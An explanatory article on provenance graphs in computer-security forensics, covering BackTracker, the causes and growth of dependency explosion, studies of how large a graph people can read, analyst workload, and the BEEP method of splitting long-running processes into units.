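# Dependency explosion and the human readability of large provenance graphs

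## What a provenance graph is and how an investigator uses one

A provenance graph is a directed graph whose edges show which programs, files, messages and actions could have influenced which others during a computer run. Investigators use these graphs to explain outcomes, such as how an intruder got into a server, where a wrong figure in a report came from, or why an automated system deleted a file. Much of the research comes from computer security, where a break-in is often discovered long after it began and the evidence is mixed with records of the machine's ordinary work. The main practical difficulty is the size of the graphs, which often exceed one million edges (Shao, Zou and colleagues, *ProGQL*, 2025), partly because a log seldom shows which of a program's inputs shaped which of its outputs.

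A provenance graph is built from a trace, the time-ordered record of a run. On an ordinary computer the trace is an audit log, in which the operating system records each time a program starts another program, reads or writes a file, or sends data over a network. Software turns the log into a graph by making each thing in it a node and each event an edge. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the graph of a web server answering a single request for a page, which has eight nodes joined by seven edges. The nodes are the command shell that started the server, three of the server's own processes (running programs), the page, a shared code library, and a network address that appears twice, once as a source of data and once as a destination.

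Every edge has a direction and a time. In most security work, the edge points the way the data or control moved, so a process that reads a file gets an edge from the file to itself. Their times determine whether two edges that meet at a node can form a chain. Shao and colleagues define an event *e*₁ from node *u*₁ to node *v*₁ and an event *e*₂ from *u*₂ to *v*₂ as a dependency if *v*₁ = *u*₂ and *e*₁ started before *e*₂ ended. A program that read a file at noon therefore does not depend on a change someone made to the file at one o'clock. Meeting this definition shows only that influence was possible, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* that two events can meet it even though no data or control flowed between them. An edge or path along which no influence passed is a false dependency.

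An investigation starts from a point of interest, the event or output whose history the investigator wants to explain. In security this is usually an alert. Backward tracing follows edges back in time from this point to everything that could have influenced it, and forward tracing follows edges forward from an event to everything it could have influenced. Suppose an attacker replaces the standard program for listing files with one that also sends users' private files to an outside site. Tracing backward from the altered program leads toward the attacker's way in, while tracing forward leads to the users who ran it and the files it sent.

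Backward tracing returns more events than the investigator wants. *Minos* (2026), which presents a recent system for attack investigation, defines the target as the smallest subgraph containing every event that is both a causal ancestor of the alert and relevant to the attack. An algorithm can determine ancestry from the edges and their times, but judging relevance requires interpreting what the events meant, which cannot be done from the graph's structure alone.

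The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general vocabulary for provenance. It distinguishes entities (things, such as a file or a dataset), activities (which occur over time and use or generate entities) and agents (people, organizations or software that bear some responsibility for what happened). An agent can act on behalf of another, which then keeps some responsibility for the result. The standard also separates use from derivation. If a painter mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not normally count as derived from that paint, even though one activity used the paint and produced the painting. Arrows in PROV diagrams point from the future to the past (*PROV Model Primer*, 2013), which is the reverse of the security convention.

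Security researchers build provenance graphs from operating-system logs. More recently, developers have begun to build them from the runs of AI agents, systems in which a language model plans steps and calls tools. The nodes in these graphs include tool calls, retrieved documents and messages between agents (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*). Investigators use both kinds of graph to find out what led to an outcome. For example, *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) begins its list of useful queries with a query for the input data that led an agent to a particular decision.

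### BackTracker

The basic method of backward tracing dates from 2003, when King and Chen described a tool called BackTracker in *Backtracking Intrusions*. Inam and colleagues call BackTracker the first demonstration that provenance could be used to investigate break-ins. Before then, an administrator who found a tampered file had to work mostly by hand, using partial logs and whatever remained on the disk, where the intruder's actions were mixed with everyone else's.

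BackTracker has one component that logs events while the computer runs and another, GraphGen, that builds the graph afterward. The logger records some of the ways processes, files and filenames can affect one another. King and Chen concentrated on what they call high-control events, which an intruder could easily use to accomplish something, such as changing a file's contents or starting a new process. Low-control events can also let one object affect another, but they mostly add noise. If the tool tracked directory reads, for instance, a process that listed the shared temporary folder would depend on every process that had ever created, renamed or deleted a file there. King and Chen justify leaving out low-control events by arguing that an intruder can hardly carry out a whole task through them alone, and that the high-control steps around them will still appear in the graph.

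GraphGen starts with the object at the point of interest and gives it a time threshold, the earliest time at which the administrator knows something was wrong with it. It then reads the log from the latest event to the earliest and checks whether each event could have affected an object already in the graph by that object's threshold. If so, GraphGen adds an edge for the event. If the event's source is not yet in the graph, GraphGen adds it too, with the time of the event as its threshold, because anything that happened to the source later came too late to matter.

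The paper works through a log of nine events, numbered 0 to 8, involving processes A to D and files 0, 1, 2 and X. The administrator knows that file X has the wrong contents by time 10.

| Time | Event in the log | What GraphGen does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A creates D | Ignores it, since D is not in the graph |
| 7 | C reads file 2 | Ignores it, since C is not in the graph yet |
| 6 | C writes file X | Adds C, with threshold 6 |
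| 5 | C reads file 1 | Adds file 1, with threshold 5 |
| 4 | A creates C | Adds A, with threshold 4 |
| 3 | A reads file 0 | Adds file 0, with threshold 3 |
| 2 | B writes file 2 | Ignores it, since file 2 is not in the graph |
| 1 | B writes file 1 | Adds B, with threshold 1 |
| 0 | A creates B | Adds an edge from A to B; A is already there |

The graph has shrunk from eight objects and nine events to six objects and six events, losing process D and file 2. File 2 was dropped because C read it at time 7, after writing the bad file, X. A method that ignored time would have kept file 2 and B's write to it.

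A reader of the finished graph still needs to check the times of events. The graph contains a path from file 0 through A, B, file 1 and C to X, but nothing can have travelled the whole path, because A created B at time 0 and read file 0 only at time 3. File 0 belongs in the graph because of a shorter path, through A's creation of C at time 4. The graph also cannot show whether the contents of file 1 affected X. GraphGen has to keep that link because C read file 1 before writing X.

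Events take time, so the full algorithm accounts for when each one starts and ends. Suppose an object O in the graph has threshold *t*, and a process P affected O from time *x* to time *y*. GraphGen adds P if *x* < *t* and gives it the threshold min(*t*, *y*). In the example, B might have been writing file 1 from time 1 to time 7. GraphGen would reach that event at time 7, before file 1 was in the graph, so it would save the event for later. When it added file 1 at time 5, it would also add B, with a threshold of 5. Using intervals matters most for memory that two processes share. Individual reads and writes there are hard to track, so BackTracker treats the whole period of sharing as one event in which each process depends on the other.

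Forward tracing reverses the test. In *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (2005), King, Mao and colleagues add an event to the graph if an object already there affected it after that object's threshold. To try both directions together, they released a modified copy of Slapper, a worm that spreads from machine to machine, on a test network of four web servers, only one of which was open to the internet. The four machines produced 1,628,937 events in a 20-minute run. An alert pointed to a suspicious process on one of the inner servers. Backward tracing from that process led to the exposed server and to a packet from outside, and forward tracing from the exposed server then led to the other two inner servers.

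To keep the backward search small, King and colleagues followed only one packet on each machine. They took the earliest process in the graph that had received anything from the network, and followed the most recent packet it had received. This works for a worm that breaks into a service and immediately starts its own program, but a more patient attacker might not fit that pattern.

### From a day's log to 28 events

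King and Chen tried BackTracker on a honeypot, a machine they had set up for intruders to attack. On March 12, 2003, they noticed that someone had modified the program that handles logins, in what they named the "bind" attack. The 24-hour log for this attack held 155,344 objects and 1,204,166 events, even counting only the first event between each pair of objects in each direction. Tracing backward from the login program cut this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events. King and Chen still judged this far too much for an administrator to analyze easily, though it was less than 1% of the original events.

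They then hid files that had been read but not written during the period, which left 575 objects and 1,014 events. Two more filtering rules reduced the graph to 24 objects and 28 events, few enough to follow as a story. The intruder got in through the web server, downloaded a rootkit (a set of tools for keeping control of a machine) and saved it in a file called "bind". Some time later, one of the two researchers logged in, noticed the strange file and ran it out of curiosity. The program then replaced several system programs, including the login program.

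Much of the clutter in the larger graph came from the researchers' own administrator sessions. Linux keeps a few files that nearly every session touches. For example, the login program reads and writes a list of current logins, so each new session depends on all the earlier ones. The command shell reads a history of past commands when it starts and commonly adds to it when it exits, so every action in a shell depends on every shell that ran before. These are true dependencies under the graph's rules, and they connect an intruder to anyone else who has used the machine. One of the two further rules made GraphGen ignore four such files by name.

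The other removed helper processes, which take input from a parent process, do something simple with it and return the result. For instance, a shell runs a small program at startup to get the user's name. King and Chen write that an administrator can also leave out whole types of events, such as low-control events, or trace backward from several points of interest and keep only what the resulting graphs have in common. Keeping only the common parts tends to bring out the early part of an attack.

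The rules carry different risks. Removing a helper process cannot cut the point of interest off from the source of the intrusion, because the helper's only live input came from a parent that stays in the graph. Hiding a file that nobody wrote during the period cannot break a chain either, though the administrator may have to extend the period if the file changed earlier. King and Chen warn that ignoring chosen objects or types of event, however, may remove a vital link and disconnect the point of interest from the source. They advise it only where it cuts the noise drastically at small risk. Their default rules include the four ignored files, so the reduction from 1,014 events to 28 relied in part on this riskier kind of filter. It was safe here because the intruder's path did not run through those files.

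The same default rules also worked for three other attacks. Two were real, and King and Chen staged the third on a machine they kept busy with web traffic and repeated compiling.

| Attack | Log | Graph before filtering | Graph after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| bind | 155,344 objects, 1,204,166 events | 5,281 objects, 9,825 events | 24 objects, 28 events |
| ptrace | the same log as bind | 552 objects, 2,635 events | 20 objects, 25 events |
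| openssl-too | 77,334 objects, 382,955 events | 495 objects, 2,414 events | 28 objects, 41 events |
| self (staged) | 2,187,963 objects, 55,894,869 events | 717 objects, 3,387 events | 56 objects, 81 events |

Log size is a poor predictor of graph size. The staged attack's log was more than forty times as long as the bind attack's, but it yielded about a third as many events before filtering because most of the machine's work had no path to the point of interest. The bind and ptrace attacks shared a log, and changing the starting point was enough to separate them. These figures are encouraging, but they cover only four attacks, and King and Chen did not test how well other administrators could read the results. They expected an administrator to run GraphGen several times, starting with a short stretch of log and heavy filtering, then including more of the log and filtering less if the cause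 did not appear.

The overhead was moderate even by the standards of the time. On the busy machine, logging slowed the work by 9 percent and filled 1.2 gigabytes of disk a day. GraphGen at first took three hours to process that log, mostly because it scanned irrelevant events. King and Chen then stored the events in a database that could fetch only those involving a given object, which cut the time for the same analysis to 26 seconds.

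Some links never appear in the log, so no filter setting can recover them. An intruder might steal a password, send it to himself over the network and log in with it a week later. BackTracker can trace damage from the second visit back to that login but no further, because only the intruder's memory connects the two visits. King and Chen say the trace would at least alert the administrator to a stolen password. To trace the theft itself, the administrator would need another point of interest from the first visit.

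## How dependency explosion arises

An audit log records what enters and leaves a process but not what the process does with its inputs. If a browser reads from twenty websites and then writes a file, the log shows twenty reads and one write but not which site the file came from. The software that builds the graph therefore follows a conservative rule and treats each output of a process as dependent on every earlier input. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, trace dependency explosion to this rule.

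The rule also inflates the results of forward tracing. *Rain* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes attackers replacing a file-transfer add-on in a finance manager's browser with a malicious version. The add-on reads many of the manager's files and sends a small portion of them to the attackers. Any file it read before a transmission could have been included in it, so the company cannot use the audit log to rule out that all of them leaked.

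### Volume, irrelevance and false dependencies

Some graphs are large simply because computers perform so many operations. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) reports that an audit log typically produces 5,000 to 500,000 records a minute, of which only a tiny part concerns an attack. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that a bank with 20,000 computers produces about 70 petabytes of logs a year, or roughly 10 gigabytes per machine per day.

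Other edges are true but irrelevant to the investigator's question, such as those through the shared system files that King and Chen filtered out. One of these files lists the attached disks. The command shell reads it at startup, so everything anyone does in a shell depends on the program that last attached a disk.

False dependencies come from the conservative rule. Finer recording can remove them, but it leaves edges that are true but irrelevant, because removing those requires judging what the investigator wants to know. Researchers do not always separate these causes. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) lists log size as a main cause of dependency explosion, alongside simple correlation rules such as linking each process to its parent. Shao and colleagues attribute the explosion to inferring dependencies mainly from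 the order of events. The dependencies implied by the rule can grow much faster than the log itself, which grows in step with the machine's work.

### How fast the dependencies grow

Take a process that alternates between reading and writing, *n* times each, and suppose that each write uses only the latest read. A mail filter that takes in one message, checks it and saves it before taking the next would behave this way. There are *n* true dependencies, one for each write. Under the conservative rule, however, the first write depends on one read, the second on two, and the last on all *n*, so the number of recorded dependencies is

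1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

For *n* = 200, this gives 20,100 recorded dependencies, of which 200 are true and 19,900 are false. The true share is 2/(*n* + 1), or about 1 percent, and it falls as the process runs. Doubling the run to 400 reads and 400 writes doubles the true dependencies but raises the recorded ones to 80,200, about four times as many.

Checking event times removes only about half of the possible dependencies. With 200 reads and 200 writes, a method that ignored time would link every write to every read, including reads that came after it, and record 200 × 200 = 40,000 dependencies.

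The log holds only 400 events, which appear as 400 edges in a graph with a single node for the process. The 20,100 dependencies are the input-output pairs implied by those edges, and they become a problem when an investigator tries to explain a particular output.

Processes also read one another's outputs. Suppose a second process reads the first one's 200 outputs in turn and writes an output of its own after each, and a third process does the same with the second one's outputs. The second process's last output depends on all 200 of the first one's outputs. The *k*th of those depends on *k* original inputs, so the number of paths from the original inputs to the second process's last output is 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100. For the third process's last output, the number of paths is the sum of *k*(*k* + 1)/2 for *k* from 1 to 200, which is 1,353,400.

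| Processes in the chain | Paths to the last output | For *n* = 200 | True paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *n* | 200 | 1 |
| 2 | *n*(*n* + 1)/2 | 20,100 | 1 |
| 3 | *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6 | 1,353,400 | 1 |

All 1,353,400 paths start from the same 200 inputs, so the investigator still has 200 candidates. But ruling out a candidate is harder because the investigator has to exclude every path from it. With three processes, the first input alone can reach the last output by 20,100 paths.

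Real programs are less regular than this model. Some outputs do draw on many inputs, such as a report compiled from hundreds of files, and many processes handle one job and exit. King and colleagues note that network services often start a new process for each request or every few requests, so the graph shows the requests separately. If a service handles all its requests in one process and an intruder takes it over, the intrusion appears to depend on every request the service had received. Long-running processes such as browsers, mail programs and servers generate most of the activity on today's machines, according to Hossain and colleagues.

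### A trojan and 225 connections

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack that illustrates the rule on a desktop computer. In 29 minutes, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails, keeping the mail program Pine and the browser Firefox open throughout. One email was a phishing message. The user clicked its link, which downloaded and ran a trojan, a malicious program that in this case opened a back door into the machine. The administrator later noticed a strange process and traced backward from it.

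The ordinary audit log produced a graph with 354 edges, joining 51 processes, 15 files and 251 communication channels. The first steps back were clear, as the strange process came from a file that Firefox had created. But Firefox had 225 network connections in the graph, and the file could have come from any of them. The phishing email was just as hard to find. Clicking the link had made Pine start a second Firefox process, which only passed the link to the one already running. The graph therefore connected the browser to Pine, and Pine to both the phishing email and the other emails, each with its own chain of mail-delivery processes.

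The connection closest in time to the file's creation was to Google, so an administrator who assumed that the file came through Firefox's most recent connection would be wrong. Firefox loads several pages at once and queues file writes for another part of the program to carry out when it is free. Between the visit to the malicious page and the writing of the file, 21 harmless connections were active.

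Lee and colleagues add that short-running programs rarely cause a dependency explosion, because each run usually serves one task. They used the trojan case to motivate a method for splitting long-running programs into smaller units.

More than a decade later, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still calls the dense histories of long-running processes a recurring challenge. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem from their work with the security team of a large internet company, especially where a trace passed through highly connected nodes. The attacks were much smaller than the graphs around them. In the 596 alerts the researchers analyzed by hand, most attack chains had 3 to 10 steps.

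### Shared files and links between machines

A file that many processes read and write can have the same effect as a long-running process. For example, if 200 shell sessions run one after another and share a history file, each session depends on all the earlier ones, which makes 19,900 dependent pairs. Hossain and colleagues warn that simple forward tracing can then return a graph with millions of nodes.

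King and Chen count these dependencies as true, but what a user types next usually doesn't depend on commands typed last week, so most of the paths that continue from the shell to the files it changes do not represent real influence. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* describes how this complicates tracing attacks spread over several login sessions. Following shared files can connect the attacker's sessions, but it also creates false dependencies.

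Routine maintenance can make an attack's effects appear to spread further. Hossain and colleagues studied an exercise in which attackers logged in with a stolen password and ran ransomware disguised as a well-known cleanup program. Just afterward, the machine's owner backed up the home directory, including files the ransomware had written, to a second computer. Forward tracing from the ransomware produced a graph with tens of thousands of nodes, largely because ordinary activity had mixed with the attack.

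Network traffic can spread dependency explosion across machines. King and colleagues give the example of an intruder who breaks into a file server from another computer, uses the file server to browse the department's website, and then launches a worm from it. A backward trace from the worm finds both the break-in and the web server, because the web server's pages had reached the file server before the worm started. The trace may then continue to other people who had used the website earlier.

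*HADES* (Liu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) counted such links for one mail server in a simulated attack on a small company network. After a day, linking machines wherever there was a network connection would have given the server 7,364 edges to and from other machines. Linking them only where someone had logged on from one to another would have given 479. The attack itself accounted for four. Some of the other edges may have been true links unrelated to the attack, so the count does not separate irrelevant dependencies from false ones. Logons were ambiguous too, because the attacker had stolen an employee's password and both had used it to reach the server from the same workstation.

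These links multiply the uncertainty already present on each machine, as in the chain of processes above. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Enabling Refinable Cross-Host Attack Investigation with Efficient Data Flow Tagging and Tracking* that joining coarse graphs from several machines through network sessions creates too many false dependencies to be useful for finding the true path.

### Why investigators keep the rule

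The main argument for the conservative rule is that it misses few dependencies. If an input influenced an output through a process, the process must have received the input first, so the graph will contain that dependency as long as the log contains both events. Extra edges leave the path to the cause in the graph, but a single missing edge can stop a trace before it reaches the cause.

Real logs have gaps, however. Li, Shen and colleagues found missing log data in 11.4 percent of their cases. The share among all alerts may be lower, because their study concentrated on alerts that the company's existing system had handled poorly. Some records had been filtered or merged too aggressively, some had never been collected, and attackers had erased others. The researchers also tested DepImpact, a tool that follows only recorded links. It found the attacker's entry point in all 50 cases with complete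 logs and in none of the 125 with gaps.

An attacker can also falsify a record as the system makes it. When a program asks the operating system to open a file, some loggers record the file's name before the system acts on the request. A malicious program can change the name in between, so the log shows a harmless file. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) found that 282 of the 407 types of request in a recent version of Linux take at least one argument that a program could alter in this way. Some newer loggers resist this by recording the request after the system has made its own copy of the arguments.

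The other reason for keeping the rule is the overhead of finer tracking. In tests by Houssel and colleagues, recording one kind of event at the operating-system level added about 1 to 9 percent to processor time, with file creation adding the most. Also tracking which input bytes flow to which output bytes inside a program would remove most of the ambiguity, but Hossain and colleagues put the overhead of such tracking at 2x to 10x. In *Rain*, Ji and colleagues put it at 4x to 20x for systems that follow every instruction. The 2018 paper by Ji and colleagues puts it at 10x to 30x across several machines.

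Hossain and colleagues consider instrumentation a bigger obstacle than speed. Fine tracking generally requires someone to add recording code to applications or the operating system, and they saw no sign that software vendors planned to do so. Coarse logging, by contrast, is built into Linux and Windows. *Rain* adds that organizations instrumenting their own programs have to repeat the work after every update, and that the added code does not cover instructions an attacker injects into a running program.

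*Rain* reduces the overhead of tracking data by recording enough of a run to replay it later, then applying the slow tracking only to the replayed processes that matter to an investigation. Recording slowed a standard benchmark by as little as 3.22 percent, but it used 2.5 to 4 gigabytes of storage a day on a desktop. *HardTaint* (2024) describes a system that aims to track data during the run, using tracing features in the processor. These features can record the path a program takes through its code with 2 to 5 percent overhead, but tracking data also requires the values the program handles, and recording those adds much more overhead.

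Even complete knowledge of a program would not always yield an exact graph. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) studies database queries, where the full text of the program is available. It proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a correct record of dependencies is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary links. Its methods are therefore also conservative, and include some false dependencies to keep all the true ones.

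## How large a graph a person can read

The conservative rule usually keeps an incident's cause in the graph, but an analyst still has to find it. Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, measure a graph's readability by how quickly and accurately people answer questions from it. In an investigation, the answers also need to be complete, because an analyst can correctly name the file that started an attack and still miss a second infected machine.

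### What security teams ask for

For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten managers of security teams, five at companies that sell attack-detection tools and five at organizations that use such tools. Four of the ten already used or built tools based on provenance graphs. Three of these four named a limit of 100 nodes for the graph that comes with an alarm, and the fourth named a limit of 10.

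The researchers then sent a questionnaire to security engineers. They received 48 responses and discarded 11 that were rushed or mostly "I don't know". Among the remaining 37, the most common choice was fewer than 50 nodes per alarm. BackTracker's final graph of the bind attack, with 24 objects and 28 events, would meet this limit.

These figures are stated preferences. Dong and colleagues did not test how well anyone could read a graph of 50 or 100 nodes. The questionnaire's options divided up the range the managers had given, so an engineer comfortable with 300 nodes had no matching option. The limits may reflect staffing as much as legibility, since eight of the ten managers said their teams or customers had a fixed number of analysts to investigate alarms.

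Most published systems produce graphs that exceed the 50-node limit. Dong and colleagues surveyed 20 papers from 2017 to 2022, 12 of which reported node counts. The counts ranged from 12 to about 176,000, and only three were below 50. Systems that detect attacks with hand-written rules generally produced smaller graphs than systems that learn a machine's normal behavior and flag departures from it.

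### Experiments on reading diagrams

Visualization researchers have tested graph reading directly, usually with node-link diagrams, which show nodes as dots and edges as lines. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (2020), Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues showed 42 graphs of 25 to 175 nodes to 22 people with a background in computer science. Participants had to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in each graph and count the nodes along it. They could answer "unsure", but they could not zoom in or trace a path with the mouse.

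| Edges per node | Size at which most answers were wrong or unsure | Edges at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

Graph sizes rose in steps of 25 nodes, so these thresholds are approximate. On graphs with six edges per node and 75 or more nodes, participants did about as well as random guessing.

Participants did not always take longer over the harder graphs. At six edges per node, response time showed no correlation with the number of nodes. Pupil size and most of the brain-activity measures rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, even after the researchers excluded the "unsure" answers. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people stopped trying but still gave an answer. A quick answer is therefore weak evidence that a graph is readable unless someone also checks that the answer is correct.

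Kobourov, Pupyrev and Saket obtained better results at similar sizes in *Are Crossings Important for Drawing Large Graphs?* (2014). In a pilot with six people, accuracy ranged from 85 percent on graphs with 100 nodes and 1.5 edges per node to 39 percent on graphs with 150 nodes and 3.5 edges per node. Average times ranged from 63 to 184 seconds. In the main experiment, 16 people each answered 64 questions, half on graphs of 40 nodes and half on graphs of 120. About 11 percent of the answers were wrong. Even if every error had been on a large graph, participants would have answered 78 percent of the large-graph questions correctly.

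The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Yoghourdjian and colleagues asked only about shortest paths and chose pairs of nodes on opposite sides of the drawing. Kobourov and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which node had the most edges. Their participants chose from a list of answers and could zoom in.

Tracing an alert back to its source is closer to the harder task, because the investigator has to follow a chain of edges. It is harder still because the investigator doesn't know where the chain ends and has to check the times of the edges along the way. But investigators can usually search and filter a graph, and program and file names give them clues that the experiments did not provide.

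There is little evidence about how well people read larger graphs in full. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 152 studies in which people used node-link diagrams. Three quarters of the studies used graphs with at most 100 nodes and 200 edges. Of the 24 that used more than 500 nodes, 20 tested interactive tools for pulling out parts of a graph, so participants mostly did not work from the whole graph.

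A bigger screen may not help people read much larger graphs. The survey describes an experiment in which a screen with 16 times as many pixels let people work with 20 times as much data. Their accuracy fell only from 95 to 92 percent, although the tasks took three times as long. But the tasks were simple searches and comparisons, and Yoghourdjian and colleagues caution against assuming that the result applies to following connections in a graph.

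### Density, layout and labels

A limit expressed only in nodes leaves out the number of edges, which predicted difficulty equally well in the 2020 experiment. Each count accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in difficulty between graphs. A graph with 50 nodes and six edges per node was about as hard as one with 100 nodes and two edges per node. A measure of how edges crossed also predicted difficulty equally well, but crossings increase as a graph grows, so this result does not separate the effect of layout from that of size.

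Kobourov and colleagues isolated the effect of edge crossings by drawing the same graph twice, once with about double the crossings. On 40-node graphs, the extra crossings lowered accuracy and raised the average time for a correct answer from 48.8 to 56.6 seconds. On 120-node graphs, the time rose from 58.0 to 62.2 seconds, but this increase was not statistically significant. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that reducing crossings helps most with small graphs.

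A matrix can replace the node-link diagram. It is a grid with a row and a column for every node and a filled cell for every edge. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested both on graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes. Matrices worked better for most tasks on graphs of more than 20 nodes, but node-link diagrams remained better for following paths.

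Later results are mixed. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) found matrices the most reliable across different tasks. Ren and colleagues had 600 participants answer questions about a social network of either 20 or 50 people. Participants answered faster and more accurately with node-link diagrams than with matrices, though the advantage was smaller for the larger network, which had only 71 edges. Ren and colleagues chose 50 because it is close to the most people that intelligence analysts generally work with in a network, since analysts first cut larger networks down to the key people.

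Neither Kobourov and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues tested how much labels matter, though labels carry much of the meaning in a provenance graph. Dong and colleagues describe an attack involving nodes named "w3wp.exe", a Windows web server, and "wevtutil", which the attacker used to cover tracks. Someone who does not recognize the names could follow every edge correctly and still miss the attack. The managers whom Dong and colleagues interviewed thought analysts could easily interpret even low-level graphs as long as the graphs were concise, and two said a novice could understand most graphs after 7 to 14 days of training.

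### Useful tools and correct answers

User studies of provenance tools could show whether trained people do better with real graphs, but only if they measure more than opinion. Mohammadi, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues (2025), in *CONnecting The EXtra doTS (CONTEXTS)*, describe a tool that shrinks a graph using outside information about an alert, such as the public description of a software flaw that could have caused it. They tried it with 18 people from industry and universities, all with some background in security.

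The participants received a graph of 3,425 nodes and 9,869 edges with an alert highlighted. They had ten minutes to look for the cause unaided, and ten more once they knew how the attack had happened. They then looked at results from several versions of the tool and had five minutes to rate each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
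| Finding the cause without the tool is infeasible | 4.22 |
| Finding it is very time-consuming even when the attack story is known | 4.28 |
| One version of the tool drastically reduces irrelevant nodes | 4.95 |
| The result is very close to the true attack | 4.56 |
| Finding the cause with the tool is much faster and easier | 4.44 |

Seventeen of the 18 said that the tool helped them identify the most relevant parts of the attack. These ratings are good evidence that people found it useful, but they do not show whether anyone reached the right answer. Mohammadi and colleagues report one such result, from the unaided task, in which one participant who knew a lot about flaws in Linux identified a major part of the attack after learning its story. They do not report how many people did so with the tool.

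The order of the tasks also favored the tool. Everyone saw its results last, after working on the same graph and learning what the attacker had done. A stronger test would give the same alert to two groups, only one of which had the tool, and score their answers against the true attack. The researchers already had a record of the true attack, which they used to score the tool's output. The output contained every edge in that record, but a reader may still not understand it.

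Many true attacks are too large to fit within the 50-node limit. The record for this attack had 362 nodes and 690 edges. The researchers tested the tool on 20 attacks, whose records ranged from 37 to 1,797 nodes, with a median of 121. Eighteen of the records had more than 50 nodes, so even a perfect tool for removing irrelevant nodes would leave them above the limit.

The typical record had about 1.9 edges per node, which puts a 121-node graph in the range where most answers in the 2020 experiment were wrong or unsure. The comparison is rough because a drawing can merge repeated events between the same two nodes into one line. The records also include every process the attack program started and everything those processes touched, which is more than a reader needs to follow the attack. Mohammadi and colleagues explain the 362-node attack with a simplified five-step drawing. To make such a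 drawing, someone has to combine or leave out true events as well as irrelevant ones.

### The workload from many small graphs

Even small graphs add up in a large organization. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines that each produce an average of 0.1 alarms a day, the upper limit that Dong and colleagues took from their questionnaire. With 50 nodes per alarm, its analysts would face

10,000 × 0.1 × 50 = 50,000 nodes a day.

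Reading all 50,000 nodes would take about 139 hours, assuming ten seconds per node. Seventeen people could not finish in one eight-hour shift. The five managers in the study whose organizations used detection tools led teams of 5 to 25 people.

At ten seconds per node, a 50-node graph would take a little over eight minutes to read. In that time, Kobourov and colleagues' participants could answer nine or ten simple questions about 40-node graphs. Analysts would dismiss some alarms at a glance, which would lower the total. But the calculation assumes that reading time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and ignores mistakes, so it probably understates the time large graphs take.

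Current systems can produce much more work than this. Dong and colleagues ran three detection systems on data from more than 300 machines belonging to a security company's customers. The table applies the same assumptions of 10,000 machines and ten seconds per node to their measurements.

| | Nodes per alarm | Alarms per machine per day | Nodes per machine per day | Reading time for 10,000 machines, in hours per day |
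|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire limits | 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 139 |
| ProvDetector | 5 | 56.3 | 282 | 7,800 |
| HOLMES | 81 | 12.1 | 980 | 27,200 |
| UNICORN | 17,853 | 0.13 | 2,321 | 64,500 |

ProvDetector produces graphs far smaller than the limit but raises hundreds of times too many alarms. UNICORN comes close to the alarm limit but presents the whole graph each time. The researchers had to rebuild ProvDetector and HOLMES from published descriptions, so the originals might perform differently, but the gap is too large for modest improvements to close.

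The number of alarms can matter more than the size of each graph. A manager at ByteDance, the social media company, accepted 100 nodes per alarm but wanted only 0.001 alarms per machine per day. For 10,000 machines, that means ten alarms and 1,000 nodes a day, which would take less than three hours to read at the same pace. All four managers who set a limit on graph size considered the number of alarms more important.

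## Splitting long-running processes into units

One way to shrink a provenance graph is to represent a long-running process as many nodes instead of one. Programmers usually build such a process around an event loop, code that waits for a request or a mouse click, handles it and waits for the next. If each turn of the loop handles one request, each turn can be its own node, called an execution unit, whose outputs depend only on that unit's inputs. For a mail filter that reads and saves 200 messages one at a time, this cuts the recorded dependencies from 20,100 to the 200 true ones.

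Lee and colleagues built a tool called BEEP on this idea and tried it on their trojan attack. They also examined 94 long-running Linux programs, including web servers, browsers, text editors and video players, and found that all of them had event loops.

However, a turn of the loop is not always a complete task. Lee and colleagues looked more closely at 14 programs and found three designs. The text browser w3m handles one user action per turn, so each turn is a complete task. The remote-login server sshd starts a new process for each connection and immediately goes back to waiting. The web server Apache divides the work among threads, which are parts of a process that run side by side. A listener thread puts each new connection in a queue, and a worker thread later takes it out and answers it. Each request therefore spans at least two units, which the tool has to rejoin after splitting the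 process.

### How BEEP works

BEEP works on compiled programs without their source code. Before a program goes into use, someone runs it one to three times on ordinary tasks while BEEP records every loop iteration and every system call (a request to the operating system). BEEP then keeps the loops that make system calls for input or output and are at the outermost level or one level inside it. These conditions rule out loops that only prepare memory and loops nested inside the handling of a single request. In Firefox, nine of 25,564 loops qualified.

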